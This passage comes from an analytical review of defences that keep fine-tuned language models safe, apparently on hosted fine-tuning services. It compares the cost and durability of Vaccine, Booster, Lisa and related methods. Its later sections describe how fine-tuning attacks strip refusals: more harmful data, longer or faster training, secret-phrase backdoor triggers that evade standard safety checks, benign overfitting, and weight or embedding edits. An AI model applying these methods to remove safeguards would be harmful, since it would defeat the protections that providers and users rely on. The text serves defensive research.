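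Booster needs 8.53 GB more memory than SFT. Huang and colleagues attribute this to storing three gradient vectors and a batch of harmful data. But LoRA trains only about 25 million parameters, so at four bytes each a gradient vector takes 0.1 GB and three take 0.3 GB. Longer harmful examples are a more likely cause, because the batch with the longest examples determines peak memory.

### Aligning on fewer examples

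Pharmacist, which selects part of the alignment data before training, reduces computing time rather than memory. Liu and colleagues report that it made SFT alignment 2.46 times as fast and cut alignment time by 57% to 58% with RepNoise and T-Vaccine. They dropped 57% of the data, keeping 5,000 of 11,604 examples, so any subset of that size would save about as much time, though the choice of examples affects how safe the resulting model is.

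T-Vaccine took 3.08 hours on 5,000 examples. If time grows in proportion to the amount of data, the full set would take about seven hours, a saving of about four hours. Liu and colleagues say that time does grow roughly this way, but they report 0.3 hours for 1,000 examples, about half of what proportional growth would give, so the seven-hour estimate is rough.

The selector also takes time to train. Each training step needs about four passes, including one that computes a separate gradient for every example. The reported savings match the cut in data so closely that they probably exclude this work. If SFT alignment runs for 20 epochs, dropping 57% of the examples saves the equivalent of about 11 full epochs. Training the selector for one epoch on the full set, with four passes per batch, would use up about four of those 11.

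Booster would benefit more, since it makes three passes on each batch. On 43% of the data, it would need only about 1.3 times as many passes as SFT on all the data. But Booster was slightly less safe on the selected examples than on the full set.

### When a one-time cost pays off

The saving from applying a defence once, during alignment, depends on how many fine-tuning jobs share the defended model. Huang and colleagues write of "millions of fine-tuning requests", but the defence can break even with far fewer.

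Let E be the extra alignment time and c the extra time that a later defence adds to each job. The early defence becomes cheaper in total after

J = E / c

jobs. Booster adds 1.32 hours, so a later defence that adds 0.01 hours per job would match this after 132 jobs. The other extra times in the Booster experiments give:

| Early defence | Extra alignment time (hours) | Jobs to match it at 0.01 hours each | At 0.05 hours | At 0.10 hours |
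|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.52 | 52 | 11 | 6 |
| Booster | 1.32 | 132 | 27 | 14 |
| RepNoise | 2.15 | 215 | 43 | 22 |

The 0.05-hour column corresponds to VLGuard as Huang and colleagues ran it in the Vaccine experiments. They mixed 500 alignment examples into 1,000 uploaded ones, which makes a job 50% longer if the number of passes over the data stays the same. A later defence that adds 0.10 hours doubles the length of each job. On these figures, a busy fine-tuning service would very quickly make up the extra time that Vaccine or Booster takes.

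The argument is weaker for Lisa, the only later-stage defence that Huang and colleagues timed alongside Booster. They write that Lisa adds overhead to every request, but they measured 0.10 hours per job both with Lisa and with plain SFT. Rounding could hide a difference of up to 0.01 hours, so Booster would need at least 132 jobs to make up for the time it adds during alignment. If Lisa adds no time at all, Booster never makes up that time.

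Lisa's measured overhead is in memory, with each job using 45.35 GB instead of 40.01. This is still less than ordinary alignment needs, so a provider that can align the model already has suitable hardware. The extra memory could matter if the provider runs several jobs on one card. A crude way to compare the two methods is to multiply memory by time. Lisa uses an extra 5.34 × 0.10 = 0.53 gigabyte-hours per job, while Booster uses an extra 57.86 × 1.86 − 49.33 × 0.54 = 81 gigabyte-hours once. By this measure, Lisa's total overhead exceeds Booster's after 152 jobs.

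Lisa probably takes no longer because it divides a fixed number of steps between the customer's data and the alignment data. That leaves fewer steps for the customer's task, which may partly explain Lisa's lower accuracy. A provider could lengthen the job to make up for this. If 10% of the steps go to alignment data, the longer job would take 0.10/0.9 = 0.111 hours, and Booster would break even after 119 jobs.

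All these calculations treat the defences as interchangeable, but Booster and Lisa protect best on different tasks. A provider that uses both has Booster's one-time overhead as well as Lisa's overhead on every job.

### Longer safety training and new models

The break-even point is low partly because the safety training in these experiments is short. Ordinary alignment on 5,000 examples takes about as long as five customer jobs. Booster adds about 2.4 times the ordinary alignment time, however long that takes.

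If a provider's safety training took 10,000 GPU-hours, using Booster throughout would add about 24,000. A later defence applied to each fine-tuning job would add the same total after 2.4 million jobs at 0.01 GPU-hours per job, or after about 240,000 jobs at 0.10. Running the defence only once could therefore still save compute for a very large service, but not for a small one.

The provider could instead finish its ordinary safety training and then add a short run with Booster or Vaccine, which would keep the extra computation close to the published figures. The Georgia Tech experiments start from models without prior safety training, so they do not show whether this would work.

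Each new base model needs its own defended alignment, so a provider with ten base models would need 132 jobs on each to recover the time spent on Booster, at 0.01 hours per job. Popular models would easily reach that number, but a specialised model with a few dozen customers might not. The provider would also have to run Booster again if it changed its safety policy and realigned an existing model.

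### Settings, data and staff work

The measured alignment times don't include the search for good settings, and Booster's protection depends heavily on those settings. Huang and colleagues tried eight values of λ and six of α, for a total of 13 configurations because both series include the default. Each configuration needs a full alignment and at least one test job, which together take 1.95 hours, so a search of this size takes about 25 hours. Including the search time raises the break-even point from 132 jobs to about 2,500 at 0.01 hours per job.

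A hyperparameter search takes much less time for a defence that leaves alignment unchanged. Huang and colleagues tried four strengths of Lisa's proximal term. Once the provider has an aligned model, each trial requires only a new customer fine-tuning job, so all four take about 0.4 hours. The five values they tried for Vaccine would take almost six hours.

The same settings also have to work for every customer task. Huang and colleagues say such settings are challenging to find and warn that this could cause problems in deployment. A careful provider would therefore test each set of settings on several tasks, which adds 0.10 hours per task. The provider might not have to repeat the search for every model, since the same settings appear to have worked on Llama2-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B.

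Data requirements differ more than computing requirements, because Booster and T-Vaccine, unlike Vaccine, need harmful answers. Huang and colleagues assume that the provider already has such data and point to public collections like BeaverTails. This is reasonable for common kinds of harm, but a provider worried about specialised harm, such as detailed help with weapons, might have to pay experts to write the answers and might also have to store them securely. For Booster, that could cost far more than the 80 minutes of computing.

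The alignment-stage methods do have a clear practical advantage once the model is ready. Akram and colleagues point out that the provider does not have to inspect uploads or do any extra computation when the model answers questions. Inspecting uploads takes computation, and privacy rules or contracts may also limit what the provider can do with a customer's data. Both methods also require only modest engineering work, since they change just the alignment training loop.

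### Larger models and other kinds of training

Model size seems the least worrying of the untested conditions, at least for training time and memory. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues timed OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on an H100 GPU, and Vaccine took 1.8 to 2.0 times as long as SFT on each. On the largest, it needed only 0.039 GB more memory, while RepNoise needed 27 GB more and nearly filled the 80 GB card. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about ten times as much computation per example as Llama2-7B, so with the same short recipe Booster would add the equivalent of about 13 hours, which is still little for a company that runs such a model. However, the largest model on which Huang and colleagues tested protection was Gemma2-9B.

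Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA would greatly increase Booster's extra memory. Booster combines three gradients at each step, and if it stores all three, it needs two more model-sized vectors than SFT. For Llama2-7B at two bytes per number, those two vectors would take about 27 GB, compared with 0.1 GB for two LoRA gradients at the same precision. Vaccine's extra memory should hardly change, because it depends on the size of the embeddings rather than on how many weights the provider trains.

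Vaccine, Booster and T-Vaccine all used LoRA. Booster performed poorly under Chen and colleagues' full-parameter attack, so a provider that offers full-parameter fine-tuning should not assume that the published settings will work.

The lack of experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback is a larger gap. *Targeted Vaccine* and the Vaccine paper both say that limited resources confined their work to SFT. Huang and colleagues note in the Booster paper that their alignment loss could come from reinforcement learning, but their experiments use SFT.

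The relative slowdown could be smaller with reinforcement learning, even if training takes more compute overall. The model has to generate answers before it can learn from their ratings, and this can take longer than the gradient calculations. If generation took 70% of each step and the gradient pass 30%, Booster's two extra passes would make the step 60% longer, instead of tripling it. This assumes that the defence needs no newly generated answers. Vaccine might need them, since a shift in the embeddings changes what the model writes as well as the probability it assigns to a given answer.

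## Whether the protection survives stronger attacks

Vaccine and Booster both protect less as an attack grows. When Huang and colleagues enlarged the user's upload, a Booster model took about twice as much data as a plain SFT model to become equally unsafe, while a Vaccine model took only about 13% to 26% more than the plain SFT model. Both methods did worse in later tests that used other training settings or hidden triggers.

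### More harmful examples

On SST2, Booster's harmful score rises from 4.8 at a harmful fraction of p = 0.05 to 25.5 at p = 0.2. Plain SFT also gets worse, so a fairer measure is the share of SFT's harmful score that remains with Booster. A share of 100% means no protection. The table sets the original results (Llama2-7B on SST2) beside retests by Nguyen and colleagues (Llama2-7B on GSM8K) and Lu and colleagues (Llama3.1-8B on SST2):

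| Harmful fraction p | Llama2-7B, SST2 | Llama2-7B, GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 16% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 27% | – |
| 0.2 | 41% | 38% | 90% |
| 0.25 | – | 48% | – |
| 0.3 | – | – | 91% |

On Llama2-7B, Booster removes about four-fifths of the harm when 5% of the fine-tuning data is harmful (p = 0.05) and about three-fifths at p = 0.2. Vaccine's protection fades at much lower values of p. In the original Booster experiments, Vaccine left 55% of the harm at p = 0.05 and 84% at p = 0.1. In the GSM8K retest, it left 67% at p = 0.05 and about 100% from p = 0.15 onwards.

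Lu and colleagues used a much stronger attack than the original test. Even at p = 0.05, plain SFT had a harmful score of 67.9, compared with 21.9 in the original test. Booster lowered the score from 67.9 to only 59.4. Results on Gemma1.1-7B were similar: at p = 0.3, Booster scored 60.9 and SFT scored 70.6. Three of Vaccine's Llama scores reappear exactly in the Qwen2.5-7B results, which looks like a copying error.

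The LoRA settings may explain part of the gap. LoRA multiplies its trained matrices by a scaling factor divided by the rank, which was 4/32 = 0.125 in the Booster experiments and 16/16 = 1 in the retest. The same change in those matrices therefore changed the model's weights eight times as much in the retest. The retest ran for 625 steps instead of 2,000, so by a rough estimate it could still change the weights 2.5 times as much in total. Lu and colleagues also report a single learning rate of 0.00001 for all methods. Booster's own recipe uses 0.0005 for alignment, so if the retest used the lower rate there too, it may have barely trained the defence into the model.

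Akram and colleagues reported a separate harm score for their test with only harmful examples. It stayed at 26 for Vaccine and fell from 27 to 19 for Booster. Training only on harmful answers should not make a model safer, so this score is probably a poor measure of the damage.

### Larger uploads

Huang and colleagues also kept p at 0.1 and varied the size of the upload. With the standard settings, the number of gradient steps is twice the number of examples. The harmful scores below come from models aligned on 5,000 examples, except in the last two columns, where the alignment set had only 500:

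| Uploaded examples | SFT | Vaccine | Booster | Vaccine (500) | Booster (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 27.7 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 | 60.2 | 26.6 |
| 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 | 72.2 | 47.5 |
| 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 | 74.8 | 67.3 |
| 2,500 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 |

The Booster model was as unsafe after 2,000 examples as the SFT model after 1,000. If we interpolate between rows, SFT reaches Booster's final score of 50.9 at about 1,285 examples, again roughly half as many as Booster took. SFT reaches Vaccine's 1,000-example score of 28.3 at about 870 examples. By this measure, the attack needs about twice as many examples against Booster as against SFT, but only slightly more against Vaccine.

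The delay also depends on how much alignment data the provider has. With 500 alignment examples, Booster reached 71.8 at the largest upload, close to the 75.3 of an undefended model aligned on 5,000. The 500-example comparison has no SFT results, so it does not show whether Booster still doubled the amount of data an attacker needed.

A larger upload at the same p contains more harmful examples and also takes more training steps. Results from the two series of experiments can be paired so that the number of harmful examples is the same:

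| Harmful examples | Uploaded examples | SFT | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1,000 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 1,500 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |

In every pair, the larger upload did more damage, although the model trained on each harmful example equally often. Extra film reviews did not weaken the attack. A likely reason is that AdamW takes steps of roughly the same length, so a longer job moves the weights further.

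A low harmful fraction therefore does not by itself show that an attack is weak. An upload of 20,000 examples at p = 0.01 contains 200 harmful examples, as many as an upload of 2,000 at p = 0.1, and fine-tuning on it takes ten times as many steps. Huang and colleagues did not test uploads of that size.

### From one simulated step to thousands

Booster penalises the drop in harmful loss over a simulated step of length 0.1, about as long as two full-sized steps of the user's fine-tuning job (roughly 0.05 each). The 2,000 steps of a standard job would move the weights about 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 2.2 if they pointed in random directions, and 100 if they all pointed the same way. The real distance is somewhere between these, or 22 to 1,000 times the length Booster simulates.

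Measurements by Lu and colleagues suggest that even the low end is far enough to matter. Harmless training on SST2 moved the weights by more than 2. When they trained the model on harmful examples with a penalty that kept it close to the safe model, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 between steps 60 and 600, while the distance stayed at about 0.9. Harmful versions of the model therefore existed within about nine times the length of Booster's simulated step, though the model and LoRA settings differed from Booster's. The provider cannot simply simulate a longer step, because Booster failed badly at a length of 0.5.

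A simple example shows how a flat start can give way to a steep fall. Let x be the distance the model has moved in a harmful direction, and suppose the harmful loss is

h(x) = 2 − sx − 0.1x²,

where s is the initial slope. Over a simulated step of 0.1, the loss drops by 0.1s + 0.001. Flattening the slope from s = 0.1 to s = 0.01 cuts this drop from 0.011 to 0.002, so Booster's penalty would record a large improvement.

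But the loss falls at a rate of s + 0.2x, which increases as the model moves. With plain gradient steps and a learning rate η, the number of steps needed to reach a distance D is about

t = ln(1 + 0.2D/s) / (0.2η).

For D = 3 and η = 0.01, this gives about 970 steps from the steeper start and 2,060 from the flatter one, by which time the harmful loss has fallen by 1.2 and 0.93 respectively. Making the start ten times flatter therefore only doubles the time the attack takes. If the loss did not bend downwards, the attack would take ten times as long. The delay therefore depends on the shape of the loss beyond the region that the penalty covers. The numbers are invented, so their resemblance to Booster's measured factor of two is a coincidence.

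Lu and colleagues argue instead that a large model has so many redundant weights that training can always get around a defence that blocks particular harmful directions. In support, they restricted harmful training to a single random direction for each layer's inputs, using eight different random choices. The resulting updates were almost at right angles to one another, and every one gave a harmful score above 65.

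This is good evidence against a defence that blocks a few directions, but Booster does not work that way. The slope of the harmful loss in any direction d of length 1 is g·d, where g is the harmful gradient, and this slope cannot exceed ‖g‖. Shrinking the gradient therefore flattens the loss in every direction, at least to first order. However, Booster leaves curvature unchecked. It compares the loss at two points on one line, so the loss may still bend downwards along any other direction.

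Vaccine has a similar limit because it prepares the model only for embedding shifts up to ρ, which the researchers set at 2 or 5 in the main experiments. In the drift test by Lu and colleagues, the average shift per layer was about 35 even with a penalty on the shift. If all 32 layers shifted by that much, the combined shift would be 35 × √32 ≈ 198, about 40 times a ρ of 5. The two papers may measure embeddings differently, so this ratio is only a rough guide.

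### Longer training and higher learning rates

The original Vaccine and Booster experiments used a learning rate of 0.00001 when training on user data. Nguyen and colleagues tested Booster at higher rates and over longer jobs, using GSM8K at p = 0.2. When they increased training from 10 passes over the data to 100 (about 630 steps to 6,300), Booster's harmful score rose considerably, while the score for their own method, Antibody, stayed below 10. Booster's score also climbed quickly as they raised the learning rate, whereas Antibody's did not rise much until the rate reached 0.0001.

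At that rate, a single AdamW step on LoRA matrices of the size estimated earlier can have a length of up to 0.5, five times that of Booster's simulated step. The comparison includes only Booster and Antibody, so it does not show how much worse plain SFT would have done under the same attacks. Antibody also has the advantage of acting during the user's fine-tuning job.

Lu and colleagues trained for up to 50 passes at the usual learning rate. The existing defences had harmful scores above 30 within ten passes, and some failed by the fifth. The length of the attack cannot fully explain this, although the paper presents it as a failure under persistent fine-tuning. With batches of 32, ten passes are about 310 steps and 50 passes about 1,560, fewer than the 2,000 in Booster's standard test. This again suggests that the LoRA settings, the base model or how Lu and colleagues aligned it contributed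 to the result.

Their own method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), remained effective for all 50 passes. Like Antibody, it keeps correcting the model during the user's training job, in this case by penalising changes in the final hidden state on a few harmful prompts. With eight such prompts, training took about 7% longer.

Li and colleagues tested Vaccine against other kinds of attack but did not vary its learning rate or training length. After testing many defences, they conclude that effectiveness depends heavily on fine-tuning settings. They recommend designing defences for the worst result across a range of settings rather than the best result at a single setting.

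A provider that sets the learning rate and the number of passes itself can reasonably discount the tests at a learning rate of 0.0001. It has less reason to discount the tests of longer training, because honest customers may need long jobs. On SST2, the provider would lose little accuracy by accepting only small uploads. Going from 500 to 2,500 examples raised Booster's accuracy from 92.7 to 94.6, while its harmful score rose from 3.8 to 50.9. But the AlpacaEval job took about 7,000 steps, and there Booster was barely safer than SFT. Nguyen and colleagues also found on GSM8K that larger uploads made models more accurate and less safe, so a limit on job size would hold back customers with harder tasks.

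### Attacks that are hard to see

An attacker can also try to make the damage hard to notice. In a triggered attack, the model learns to give harmful answers only when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Lu and colleagues tested this with a mixed upload in which harmful prompts had harmful answers if they carried the phrase and refusals if they did not. The harmful scores on Llama3.1-8B with SST2 were:

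| Method | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.2 | 65.7 |
| Vaccine | 2.3 | 67.2 |
| Booster | 1.6 | 63.2 |
| Lisa | 2.1 | 31.4 |
| DeepAlign | 2.7 | 16.9 |
| SBR | 1.8 | 4.7 |

Vaccine and Booster gave essentially no protection once the phrase appeared. With 1,000 test prompts, the difference between two scores in this range has a standard error of about two points, so neither method clearly differs from SFT. Lisa and DeepAlign, which both act during the user's fine-tuning job, did much better. DeepAlign holds the first few words of the model's answers close to those of the safe model.

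The low scores without the trigger are weak evidence for the defences, since plain SFT scored only 3.2. The upload contained refusals, which taught the model to refuse ordinary harmful prompts. The attack is therefore dangerous for a provider that checks finished models with a standard set of harmful prompts, because all six models would look safe.

The test does not show that triggers defeat Vaccine and Booster in particular, because in the same paper both methods were already weak against an open attack with the same number of harmful examples. At p = 0.05, Booster scored 59.4 and Vaccine 58.7, compared with 67.9 for SFT. The trigger removed most of that small advantage. A more informative test would add the trigger under the original Booster settings, where Booster works well against open attacks.

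Some attacks need no harmful examples. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small safety-trained models on a handful of harmless questions and answers until the models overfitted. Filtering the upload for harmful content would not have caught either attack. On 50 harmful test prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% in a three-billion-parameter Llama model and from 100% to 22% in a four-billion-parameter Qwen model.

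They did not test this attack on a model trained with Vaccine or Booster. There is less reason to expect Booster to work against it, because Booster's added term covers only steps on harmful data. Booster's low harmful score after fine-tuning on clean SST2 data is weak evidence here, since ordinary film reviews are very different from data chosen to cause overfitting. Vaccine does not depend on what causes the embeddings to shift, so in principle it could help if the shift stayed small.

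### Attackers who hold the weights

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied defences against attackers who have a copy of the weights. They reran fine-tuning attacks on published defences and found that small changes, such as a new random seed or a different training configuration, could break safeguards that had looked durable in the original tests. They concluded that evaluations of durability can easily mislead, and urged developers to limit their claims to well-defined threats.

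According to Huang and colleagues, the study tested RepNoise and TAR, which failed in some unusual attack cases. It did not test Vaccine or Booster, so it is not direct evidence against either. But TAR trains against a variety of simulated attacks, each with many steps. If that does not prepare a model for small changes in the attack, there is little reason to expect Booster's single simulated step to do so. The best available hint comes from the full-parameter attack by Chen and colleagues, which an attacker with the weights could also run. Booster's harmful score under that attack was 25.9, only seven points below SFT's.

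Li and colleagues did test Vaccine against attackers who can alter the weights, although these attackers wanted to plant a hidden trigger that changes a classifier's labels. One attack was the direct edit to the weights described earlier. The share of eligible test inputs on which it succeeded was:

| Model and task | No defence | Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, SST2 | 20.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama-1B, AGNEWS | 0% | 12.5% |
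| Llama-3B, SST2 | 1.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3B, AGNEWS | 40.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-4B, SST2 | 10.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-4B, AGNEWS | 0% | 0% |

Vaccine made the attack more successful in three cases and less successful in two. Li and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's training may change the weights in a way that sometimes makes them easier to edit. The percentages may also be unstable, because they count only inputs that the model first classified correctly, and some of these models did so for less than a third of inputs.

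The other attack plants its trigger in the model's input embeddings. It succeeded on every triggered input in all three Vaccine models. With RepNoise, it succeeded on 98% of triggered inputs in the smallest model and 100% in the other two. Neither defence was designed to stop this attack. The results show that hardening a model against harmful fine-tuning does not make it generally resistant to tampering, but they do not measure how quickly an attacker could remove its refusals. Li and colleagues did not include Booster in these tests.

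### Whether a delay is worth having

Defenders can accept most of this and still argue that a hosted service benefits from making attacks harder. The attacker cannot choose the optimiser or retry thousands of times unnoticed, and each extra harmful example gives a filter another chance to catch the attempt. The moderation model described earlier missed 7.71% of harmful examples, so an attacker would have to submit about 1,300 to get 100 past it. If a defence doubled the number needed to 200, the attacker would have to submit about 2,600, and the filter would flag about 1,200 more.

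That argument is weaker when the attacker is deliberate. A provider that ignored 1,200 warnings would probably ignore another 1,200, and an attacker who disguised the data might trigger few warnings. Harmful examples are also free to download, so needing twice as many is a small obstacle.

The reply is much stronger for customers who include harmful data by accident, because they do not adapt to the defence, hide a trigger or try again with different data. If 50 of a customer's 1,000 examples are harmful, Booster's harmful score is 4.8, compared with 21.9 for SFT, without anyone inspecting the upload. Tolerating twice as much harmful data is valuable here because many accidental uploads would contain too little to make Booster fail.

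Researchers would have to measure directly whether the delay also matters against deliberate attackers. They could fix the provider's training settings and filter, set a maximum acceptable harmful score, and count how many harmful examples it takes to exceed that score with SFT, Vaccine and Booster. The attackers should know which defence the provider uses, as Li and colleagues recommend for defence testing in general, and should be free to choose the size and content of the upload, including triggers and entirely harmless data. Researchers should repeat each attack with several random seeds and report, for each defence, the smallest number of examples that any attack needed. The fine-tuning jobs should also be long enough for honest customers to learn demanding tasks. If Booster still required several times as many examples as SFT, the extra alignment time would provide real protection against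 deliberate misuse, but if the advantage disappeared under the best attack, providers should treat Booster mainly as a safeguard against careless uploads.
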